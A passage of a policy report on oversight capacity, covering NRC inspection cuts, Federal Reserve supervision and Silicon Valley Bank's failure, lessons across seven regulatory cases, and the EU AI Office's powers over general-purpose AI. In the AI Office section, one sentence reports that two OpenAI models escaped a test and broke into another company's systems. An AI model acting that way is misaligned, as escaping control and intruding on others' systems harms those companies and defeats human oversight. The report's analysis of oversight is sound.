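That pressure has returned. Technology companies want nuclear power for their data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 and planned to restart. The ADVANCE Act of that year required the NRC to work more efficiently. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, went much further, directing the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, cap the hourly fees it can collect for each review, and cut staff overall, though it allowed growth in licensing.

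The NRC has been losing people as this work grows. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, from September 2026, reports a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, or roughly a sixth of the workforce, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given the agency powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 the NRC had used neither, though it had given $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. The NRC said it first needed to work out which staff it lacked, and it had repeatedly delayed the planning tool meant to do this.

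Other measures could reduce the work per application. One NRC official says AI is cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026). A rule that became final in October 2026 lets companies reuse test data from Energy Department and military reactors, according to Newsroom America. But overhauling the rules also takes staff time. The NRC is working on 27 sets of new rules, including a 553-page licensing proposal described by Patel (2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which wants lower application fees, warns that sweeping reform can slow an agency for years while everyone learns the new system.

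The NRC is also cutting inspections. On 25 March 2026 it voted for changes that would reduce routine inspection hours by 38% when combined with others already made or proposed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site would fall from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250. Each site keeps its two resident inspectors, who will take on some of the regional specialists' work. In April the commissioners decided to let plants lead their own security drills by 2028 while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

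There is a reasonable case for some reduction in inspection. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) shows that events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024, and that scrams since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. These figures do not depend on how hard inspectors look. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from the inspections the NRC is now cutting, and Davis-Besse's figures were good while the hole there went undetected. The agency will also record fewer minor faults under the new rules, so a future fall in recorded faults will be weak evidence of better safety.

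The NRC's commissioners have told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". The Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for much the same priority in 1979, although today's plants have a far better record. In September 2026 the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the agency sent a letter, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asking what decline in performance would lead it to restore a requirement. The NRC would do well to set that threshold before the cuts take full effect, and to base it on its resident inspectors' reports as well as the number of shutdowns.

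## Supervision of large US banks after 2008 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) rebuilt its supervision of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis, much as the NRC rebuilt nuclear inspection after Three Mile Island. Unlike the nuclear industry, which then stopped growing, the banks kept growing, but the Fed stopped adding supervisors around 2016. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and failed on 10 March 2023. The Fed's supervisors knew about many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them.

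### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009 investors had good reason to distrust banks' capital figures, because Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had both met their requirements until they collapsed. Between late February and late April, the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC tested all 19 American banking groups with more than $100 billion of assets. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, called this simultaneous review unprecedented.

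The regulators began by writing two scenarios for the economy, which every bank had to use. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a paper on the method, gives the figures:

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | Adverse, 2009 | Adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

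The baseline was the average of professional forecasts. The regulators wanted the adverse scenario to be severe but plausible, and put the chance of such high unemployment in 2010 at about 10%. They were a little optimistic about the first year, when unemployment averaged 9.3%.

Each bank then estimated its losses and income for both years under both scenarios. The regulators supplied a range of likely loss rates for each of 12 kinds of loan, and a bank that wanted to assume smaller losses had to provide strong evidence. The five banks with the largest trading businesses also had to estimate their losses if the market movements of late 2008 happened again. All 19 banks submitted detailed data, which for mortgages included borrowers' credit scores, loan size relative to home value, and how well borrowers had documented their income.

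More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts checked the results. Many worked in teams that each studied one type of asset across all 19 banks, so they could see when one bank's assumptions were more optimistic than the others'. They also ran their own models on the banks' data and changed the estimates that looked too low.

The last step was to calculate how much capital each bank needed. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $30 billion of common equity, the capital that belongs to its ordinary shareholders. In the adverse scenario it loses $45 billion and has $25 billion of income and reserves to absorb them, so it ends 2010 with $10 billion of equity, or 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The regulators wanted at least 4%, so this bank would have to raise another $10 billion.

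On 7 May the regulators published each bank's projected losses, its resources and the capital it needed (Federal Reserve (2009)). They normally keep examination results secret, but they hoped publishing these would reassure investors. Ten of the 19 banks needed about $75 billion in total. They had until 8 June to write a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009). Nine met the deadline, and the Treasury put more money into the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

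The test used about eight people per bank, only slightly more than the five or so in the SEC's programme for investment banks. But the regulators could compel every bank to take part, and comparing the banks showed them which estimates to question. The Treasury had also promised capital to eligible banks that could not raise it elsewhere, so the regulators could announce that a bank was billions of dollars short with less risk of starting a run. Investors' confidence recovered that spring, although the government's other rescue measures must have helped.

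### Annual tests and permanent teams

The Fed made the exercise annual. From 2011 it also reviewed large banks' capital plans, and it could stop a bank from raising its dividend if the plan was too weak.

The Fed gave each large bank a dedicated supervisory team, which met managers and read internal reports throughout the year. Other examiners carried out "horizontal" reviews, asking the same questions at several banks, as in the 2009 test. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by roughly 50% after the crisis to examine more banks in more depth.

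In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its stress test models and inviting comments on future changes to them (Federal Reserve, 2026). Publication would let outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it would also let banks move into assets whose risks the models underestimate.

### What more supervision buys

Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so simply comparing banks that receive more and less supervision would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the Fed's district boundaries, which date from 1913. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the banking groups based in its own district. In 2014 the largest group in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion of assets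 could therefore receive much more attention from supervisors in St Louis than it would in New York.

Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top banks in each district (the five largest, plus any close in size to the fifth) received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and risk would predict. The researchers matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top banks' share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower than their matches', and the gap in risk widened in downturns. The top banks were about as profitable as their matches and did not grow significantly more slowly. The results imply that 20% more supervisory hours reduce the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9% to 10%, which makes the bank safer by about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

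This is good evidence that supervision works, but it does not show which part works. A bank that dominates its region might also be safer for other reasons, such as loyal customers. The study also leaves out the very largest banks, which the Fed worries about most, because they had no match.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) used the same kind of time records to study how the Fed divides its supervisors among banks. It estimated that a 10% larger bank takes only about 6% more work to supervise equally well, so a bank that doubles in size needs about 52% more. Actual hours rise in proportion to size, because supervisors care much more about trouble at large banks. An earlier draft, *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), found that hours rise more slowly than size, so these estimates depend somewhat on the method.

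To measure the effect of supervision, they looked for changes in a bank's supervisory hours that were unrelated to its condition. For example, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. They found that doubling a bank's supervisory hours cuts its chance of failing or receiving a failing rating the next year from 5.3% to about 3%. For banks that already have a failing rating, the chance falls by 8 percentage points.

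They also estimated that if the Fed had entered 2007 with its 2014 staff, banks would have suffered about 10% less distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the distress would probably have happened anyway. After 2008 the Fed moved so many supervisory hours from small banks to large ones that risk rose more at the small banks than it fell at the large ones. This may still have been the right choice, because the failure of a large bank does far more damage.

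### How SVB outgrew its supervisors

SVB's customers deposited the money that investors were pouring into technology companies, mostly in accounts too large for federal insurance to cover fully. SVB put much of it into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. By the time SVB failed, it had about $212 billion of assets.

The Federal Reserve assigned banks to supervisory teams by size. Until July 2018, banks with more than $50 billion of assets went to the stricter large-bank programme. The Fed then raised the threshold to $100 billion, which delayed Silicon Valley Bank's move into that programme by at least three years, according to the Fed's April 2023 review of the bank's failure.

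As a regional bank, SVB had about eight supervisors, and its examiners generally came from pools that covered smaller banks. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a bank that triples in size, as SVB was about to do, needs about 93% more supervision.

SVB crossed the threshold for large-bank supervision in February 2021. The San Francisco Fed asked in March for 12 more people, to bring the supervisory team to 20, and the Federal Reserve Board approved them in June. At the end of 2022 the team had 15 full-time employees. Staff described a "cliff effect" in the Federal Reserve's review, because they had to build a new team and start new kinds of examination at once. They had not prepared earlier partly because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards to a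 bank below the threshold.

The new team issued its first ratings in August 2022, 18 months after SVB had crossed the $100 billion threshold. If a bank is growing fast enough to triple in two years, a team that needs 18 months would have to start when the bank had about $44 billion to have ratings ready by the time it reached $100 billion. Starting at the old threshold of $50 billion would have given the team about 15 months, which is nearly enough.

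Supervisory staffing also fell behind bank growth across the Fed as a whole. From 2016 to 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3%. Consumer prices rose by about 22% over the same period, so assets grew by only about 12% after inflation. By Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate, that growth would require roughly 7% more supervisors. The overall shortage was therefore probably around a tenth, much less serious than the shortage at SVB.

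### Thirty-one open findings

The larger team quickly found serious problems. In November 2021 it issued six findings on how SVB managed its liquidity. In May 2022 it issued three more, on the board of directors, internal audit and risk management. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

Supervisors took much longer to see the danger from interest rates. SVB had broken its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing the assumptions in its model, and it removed hedges that would have protected it. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in 2020 and 2021 but mentioned them only informally, and issued no formal finding until November 2022.

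SVB's ratings lagged behind its supervisors' findings. In late 2021 the new supervisory team considered rating the bank's governance deficient but decided it lacked the evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. It gave the lower rating in August 2022. From July 2022 SVB also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. These failures broke a federal rule and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors treated the shortfall as "operational" and kept the liquidity rating satisfactory.

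The August rating was supposed to lead to a memorandum of understanding, the kind of informal agreement the OTS had sought from Washington Mutual. Lawyers and supervisors from the San Francisco Reserve Bank, the Board and the state of California had to agree on it, and they also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. More than seven months later it was still a draft, and SVB failed before they could deliver it. In 2021, staff had also told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, but they dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

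On 14 February 2023, Fed staff briefed the Board on the effects of rising interest rates and named SVB as a bank with significant risks. On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. Washington Mutual's depositors had taken eight days to withdraw $16.7 billion.

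The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the research blog beSpacific. At perhaps $200,000 per person a year, that would pay for 1,000 supervisors for 80 years.

### Weak rules, a cautious culture or a fast run

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the 2023 review and partly blamed weaker rules. Congress relaxed the requirements for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed followed with its own rule in 2019. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have needed about 9% more liquid assets than it had in December 2022, and about 17% more in February 2023. It would also have had to subtract $1.9 billion of unrealised losses from its capital. In May 2023 the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, replied that the changes had little to do with the collapse.

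The old rules would probably not have saved SVB once the run began, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay 85% of its deposits in two days. The rules also did not count losses on bonds that a bank planned to hold until they matured, and SVB had about $15 billion of such losses. Annual stress tests might have missed the problem too, since the Fed's adverse scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low. A shortfall under a stricter liquidity rule could have forced SVB to act earlier, but SVB was already breaking one liquidity rule and its supervisors had tolerated it.

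In March 2026 the Fed said it had hired an outside investigator to conduct a second review of the failure (Schroeder (2026), *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, had been asking for such a review since 2023. The initial findings from September 2026 blame a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and scattered decision-making, not deregulation or social media (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*).

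The two reviews agree that supervisors were too slow and too keen on consensus, but they disagree about why. Staff told Barr's reviewers that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. But the Federal Reserve notes that in 2011 its inspector general studied 35 bank failures and found that examiners had often identified the main risks without acting in time. The shift around 2018 probably made an existing weakness worse.

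Both officials had a stake in the answer. Barr wanted tougher rules, while Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes and wants narrower supervision. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, reports that the preliminary findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews, so they add more interpretation than new evidence.

The run was so fast that regulators had to close SVB on a Friday morning without a buyer ready, but its speed does not explain the 16 months that had passed since the six liquidity findings. Supervisors have almost no time to act once a run this fast starts, so delay beforehand does more damage.

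Understaffing therefore mattered more before 2021, when a larger team could have found the same faults while SVB was much smaller. After that, the team had enough people to find the faults but needed agreement from too many others to act on them. The Board's staff did not see this as a weakness at the time, and in 2022 they rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong".

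### The staff cuts announced in 2025

On 30 October 2025 Bowman told employees that the Board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. She expected most of the cuts to come from retirements and voluntary departures. The plan covers the Board's staff in Washington, not the examiners at the twelve Reserve Banks, who do most of the daily supervision.

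Bowman finished reorganising the division in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In October she announced that the Fed would also group its bank supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026).

Bowman argues in *Modernizing financial regulation* that supervisors spend too much time on paperwork and too little on the risks that can destroy a bank. She uses SVB as the example and concludes that "more findings do not equal better supervision". SVB's open findings give her argument some support. Of the 31, 15 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. A bank's managers could easily lose sight of seven urgent problems in a list that long.

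But six of those seven findings had been open since November 2021, and supervisors still did not enforce them. Shorter lists will help only if supervisors use the time they save to press banks harder. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* reports Bowman's own view that supervisors knew of the major vulnerabilities at least nine months before the failure, which supports faster decisions more than it supports fewer staff.

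Cutting the Federal Reserve Board's staff in Washington could speed up supervisory decisions or slow them down. At SVB, examiners in San Francisco usually sought the Board staff's agreement before changing a rating, and any enforcement action against a bank of that size needed the Board staff's approval. If the Fed lets the Reserve Banks decide more on their own, a smaller Board staff could mean less delay. If it keeps the same approval requirements, fewer people will handle the requests, and decisions could take longer. The studies of supervisory hours cannot settle this because they counted the time of Reserve Bank examiners but not of the Board's staff.

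Berry reports that Bowman's October plan also raises the size at which banks face tougher standards. This will let supervisors concentrate on the largest banks, but the next bank that grows as fast as SVB will be even bigger when those standards apply to it. The Fed could reduce that risk by also moving a bank to the stricter programme when it grows unusually fast, whatever its size.

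## What kept oversight in step, and what did not

The overseer caught up with its industry and then kept pace for decades in only two of the seven cases, drug review and nuclear power. The Federal Reserve caught up after 2008 but had fallen behind again by 2021. The SEC and the FAA have fixed some of the weaknesses that the flash crash and the 737 MAX exposed. The SEC's programme for investment banks and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) both closed without catching up.

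| Case | What outgrew the overseer | Who paid for oversight | Who held the data | Could the overseer stop the activity? | What triggered reform | Time to catch up | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading (SEC, CFTC) | Speed and number of orders | Congress; industry paid for the audit trail | Exchanges and brokers, in separate records | Yes, through automatic pauses | 2010 flash crash | 5 weeks for pauses, 14 years for the audit trail | Pauses yes, data partly |
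| Aircraft (FAA) | New software in an old design | Mainly taxes; Boeing paid its own checkers | Boeing | Yes | Two crashes | 21 months for a new law; some fixes still open in 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Investment banks (SEC) | Debt and mortgage holdings | Congress | Banks, open to the SEC | Doubtful; banks could leave | 2008 collapses | Never | No |
| Savings banks (OTS) | Riskier loans | The banks, through fees | Banks, open to examiners | Yes | 2008 failures | Never | No |
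| Medicines (FDA) | Number of applications | Now mostly companies, through fees | Companies, which must hand it over | Yes, before sale | Long delays and AIDS protests | About 9 years | Over 30 years; weaker since 2025 |
| Nuclear power (NRC) | Number and size of reactors | Taxes, then mostly fees | Plant owners, open to inspectors on site | Yes | Three Mile Island | 2 years for inspectors at every site; longer for safety gains | Over 40 years; now shrinking |
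| Large banks (Federal Reserve) | Banks' growth | The Fed's own income | Banks, open to supervisors | Yes | 2008 crisis | 3 months for the first stress test, years for staff | Partly |

### More staff

Extra staff made the clearest difference at the FDA, where the problem was a backlog. Reviewers knew how to judge a drug and could refuse to approve it, so more reviewers meant faster decisions. Extra examination hours did not bring a similar improvement at the OTS. The agency raised its hours at Washington Mutual (WaMu) by 77% in four years but never issued a formal order over the bank's lending.

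In four of the seven cases, the overseer's staff noticed a central danger before the failure. They saw the mortgage risks at Bear Stearns and WaMu, the poor liquidity management at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and the operators' mistake that later wrecked the reactor at Three Mile Island. A larger staff might have noticed sooner, but someone with authority still had to act.

*Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* blames the inaction before 2008 partly on examiners' incentives, which favoured leaving banks alone. It proposes rewarding examiners for the long-term health of their banks and for well-timed decisions to seize failing ones. This addresses the right problem, but examiners often have little influence on a bank's health, and a bonus tied to it could tempt them to play down bad news.

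### Why fees worked at the FDA and not at the OTS

Washington Mutual (WaMu) paid the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) at least $30 million a year. At the FDA's rates for 2027, a drug company with 50 products and two new applications would pay about the same. That would be roughly 2% of the FDA's yearly fee income, while WaMu supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue. Unlike the drug company, WaMu could also move to another regulator and take its fees with it.

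What the companies wanted for their money mattered even more. Drug companies were paying for faster reviews, while WaMu had little use for more examiners and much to gain from lenient ones.

The NRC falls between the two. Reactor owners cannot choose another regulator, but once their plants are running they have no queue to shorten.

Tying fees to workload is therefore a good way to fund an overseer if firms need its approval and cannot choose a different regulator. Even then, the money has to add staff, which it has recently failed to do at the FDA.

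### Data, permission and presence

The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX shows how much harm can follow when a regulator lacks an important fact. The SEC had the important facts about Bear Stearns but did not act on them. An overseer needs a right to data, but that right achieves little if nobody has decided in advance which findings will lead to action. Who runs the system that holds the data also matters, as the SEC learned after leaving the firms it regulates to run its audit trail.

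A regulator's power to withhold permission gives firms a reason to answer its questions quickly. This works well at the FDA, but the FAA had the same power over the Boeing 737 MAX and did not know which questions to ask.

Permanent inspectors can discover things that never appear in a filing, but those at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant worked there for years while the reactor's lid corroded. In a similar case from banking, *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) recounts a 2010 hearing at which a congressman complained that neither the New York Fed nor the SEC had stopped Lehman Brothers from disguising its debts, although officials were on site.

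There is still good evidence for frequent contact. When Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners, they found that some banks' reported figures began to change shortly before an examination by the tougher federal examiners. Supervision also became more lenient when state and federal examiners started taking turns instead of both examining a bank in every period. A firm that knows when the strict inspector is coming can prepare, which is much harder when the inspector works on site.

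### Rules that need little checking

Price bands on shares and the FAA's limit of 38 MAX aircraft a month both worked with very little supervision. Bear Stearns and WaMu, however, met their capital requirements until they collapsed. The capital ratio looked as simple as the other two limits, but a bank could improve it by changing a model or overvaluing a mortgage security, whereas Boeing could not deliver a 39th plane in a month without someone noticing. Simple rules work best when they rely on a number that a firm cannot change without also changing the risk.

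Simple rules also leave less room for leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found the widest gap between state and federal ratings in the score for a bank's management, probably the part of the rating that depends most on an examiner's judgement. But a simple rule covers only dangers that someone has foreseen, and few people had thought of banning trades at a penny a share before May 2010.

### Reform after a disaster

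Disasters have led to much of today's strict oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the first federal aviation safety law, because they thought aircraft would not succeed commercially without federal standards. Lawmakers did tighten those standards after later crashes. No single catastrophe led to the FDA's 1992 fee law. In both cases, the industry expected to earn more under a stronger regulator.

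A disaster does not guarantee a good reform. Congress created the OTS itself in response to a wave of savings bank failures. In the 2012 book *Regulatory Breakdown*, Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, the book's editor, argue that after a disaster lawmakers often act before they have the facts and use the occasion to pass measures they already wanted. They also warn that hasty reforms can contribute to later disasters, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013).

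Offshore drilling oversight is a good example of hasty reform. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, the Interior Department announced it would split up its drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service. Officials reasoned that an agency that also leased out the seabed and collected oil revenue could not police the oil companies properly.

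Carrigan tested this theory on 144 federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to almost every government programme between 2002 and 2008. After allowing for differences in funding and political leaning, he found that agencies that combined regulation with other work did perform worse than the rest. The Cato Institute, reviewing the later book version, puts their average score 32% below that of agencies that only regulate. But they did about equally badly at both kinds of work, which counts against the claim that they had neglected regulation in favour of their other duties.

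The scores are imperfect because they measure whether a programme met its stated goals, and those goals may have been easier to meet in some agencies than in others. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests that the trouble comes largely from having to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. That would apply to an agency that has to both promote and punish an industry.

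Giving regulation and promotion to separate agencies doesn't guarantee that the regulator will put safety first. In 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, Congress moved nuclear safety from the agency that promoted nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which still put licensing ahead of safety.

### What seven cases cannot show

Most of these cases are well documented because something went wrong. Carrigan points out that people overestimate how common an event is when the examples are memorable, and a list of famous failures can make regulatory failure seem more common than it is. Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *Has the U.S. Regulatory System Broken Down?* (2012) that regulation aims to manage risk, almost never to eliminate it, so a disaster alone does not prove that the regulator failed.

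A single disaster is reason to hold an inquiry but not yet to abolish the agency, because good overseers can have disasters too. If a good overseer keeps the chance of a disaster to 2% a year and a poor one allows 10%, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 years is 33% under the good overseer and 88% under the poor one. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of overseer equally likely should, after seeing a disaster in that time, put the chance that the overseer was poor at about 73%.

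Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, but similar banks had about ten each and survived. Inquiries rarely count the warnings about dangers that never materialised, so the conclusion that staff had often seen the danger probably overstates how easy it was to recognise.

When supervision works, nobody writes an inquiry report, but researchers can sometimes detect its effects when supervision changes for unrelated reasons. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2017) studied banks for which the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site monitoring. These banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and the market value of their shares fell by 7% relative to book value. Less supervision seems to have hurt shareholders, who supposedly bear its cost.

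Capacity is also hard to separate from political will. For years Congress watched how much money the Minerals Management Service collected and paid little attention to how well it regulated. Such an agency may lack inspectors because those in power don't want many inspections. Investigators had found employees accepting gifts from oil companies, which made regulatory capture an obvious explanation for the Gulf oil spill. But *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports Carrigan's reply that most of this misconduct took place in the revenue unit, far from the regulatory offices.

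In several of the seven cases, an agency's headcount partly reflects what politicians wanted a few years earlier. Elected officials chose to shrink the workforce at the FDA and the NRC, and Fed supervisors felt pressure from about 2018 to go easier on banks. State and federal bank examiners provide the best evidence that the will to regulate matters separately from capacity, because they applied identical rules to the same banks and still reached different ratings.

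### How AI resembles and differs from these industries

Oversight can fail even when a regulator has few firms to supervise. The SEC had just five investment banks, and the FAA office that missed the danger of MCAS dealt with one company. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, which should make it easier to oversee than thousands of small banks, but also gives each developer more influence over its regulator. If five developers split the cost of a regulator equally, each would supply 20% of the regulator's budget, a larger share than WaMu supplied to the OTS.

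The industry may not stay this concentrated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should build capacity partly in case more companies reach the frontier or progress becomes harder to predict. An overseer that knew five companies well would then need to work differently, as the SEC did when trading spread from one exchange to many.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety. Drug researchers can count heart attacks, and the NRC can count emergency shutdowns. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists possibly ambiguous safety goals and the "black box" nature of the models among the ways AI differs from nuclear power. The black box problem may matter more. At Boeing and Bear Stearns, somebody inside the company usually knew what the overseer needed to know. An AI developer may not know what its own model can do, so an overseer with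 full access to the company's files could still miss a danger that only testing would reveal.

Test scores are a poor measure of safety because developers can train for the test. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulating a market with six developers and 51 customer groups. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most tests but moved them further away on a few. The simulation is highly simplified and did not measure danger, but it suggests that secrecy alone does not make a test valid.

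The lack of a common measure also makes it harder to apply methods from banking regulation to AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced after 2008 to risks building up inside AI developers. A bank's capital can absorb a loss from any source because every loss is measured in dollars, but no single reserve an AI company could hold would offset the harm from both a cyberattack and a biological weapon.

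Product cycles are far shorter in AI than in any of these industries. Boeing has built versions of the 737 under one type certificate since 1967. The two most recent landmark models on Understanding AI's list came out six months apart. At that pace, two landmark models would appear during one standard FDA review, and four in the two years the NRC took to put inspectors at every plant. Of the reforms in the seven cases, only the trading pauses and the first stress test took less than six months.

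Developers also use their models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that companies need the FAA's permission to test-fly a new aircraft and the NRC's to build a test reactor, but it considers dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides closer parallels to AI because their harm can spread widely and is hard to undo. A ban on release would put less pressure on an AI developer than on a drug company, because an unreleased model can still write the company's code and speed up its research, while an unapproved drug earns nothing.

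Overseers of AI have one advantage, because no earlier industry made a product that could do so much of the inspector's work. An AI model can read thousands of internal records or draft new tests. This would help most with the problem that defeated the SEC's audit trail, a workload that grew tenfold beyond the plan. But the overseer would probably be using a model built by one of the companies it oversees. The SEC did something similar when it bought its MIDAS system from a high-frequency trading firm, but MIDAS only displayed data and did not judge them. An overseer could give the same records to models from two rival developers and have its staff read the cases where the models disagree, though it would still miss any fault that both overlook.

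## The EU AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from them, test their models, restrict sales and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Office's safety team had about 40 people when the powers took effect. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

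### What the Act requires of model providers

Most of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use, such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which covers all the leading models. Providers must test these models and protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical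 and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how a provider can comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what the Office should receive under these rules. A provider must notify the Office when a model in training is likely to cross the systemic-risk threshold, and a signatory must also send its general safety framework. The Office should therefore know about a major model before customers do. The signatory must supply a report on its tests and safeguards by the time it releases the model, although it can sometimes take 15 more working days.

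The Code leaves the choice of tests largely to the provider, which must use methods it considers "appropriate" or "state of the art" and justify them. The SEC gave investment banks similar freedom when it let them calculate their capital with their own models. A provider doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model, so unlike a drug company, it can keep selling while the Office reads its report.

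### The Office's powers since August 2026

| Power | What the Office can do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents, summaries of training data and test reports | 91 |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code | 92 |
| Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 |
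| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

The Office normally starts by reviewing documents. It can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of outside scientists. The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen. Officials can also interview a company's staff.

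A 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refusing documents or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to those failures too. Under a 1% maximum, a company might find it cheaper to hide a serious fault than to admit it.

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it orders a change. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Office of Thrift Supervision also preferred agreements to orders, and Washington Mutual used those agreements to delay for years. Binding commitments are stronger than those agreements, but the AI Office still needs people to check that the provider keeps them.

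The Office also has a confidential whistleblower tool, which makes speaking up easier for people like the Boeing employees who knew about the ten-second test but doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

The Act does not provide for resident inspectors, and most of the leading developers do their research in the United States. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it but cannot use physical force. It would need national authorities for that, and they can act only on their own territory.

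### Staff, pay and outside experts

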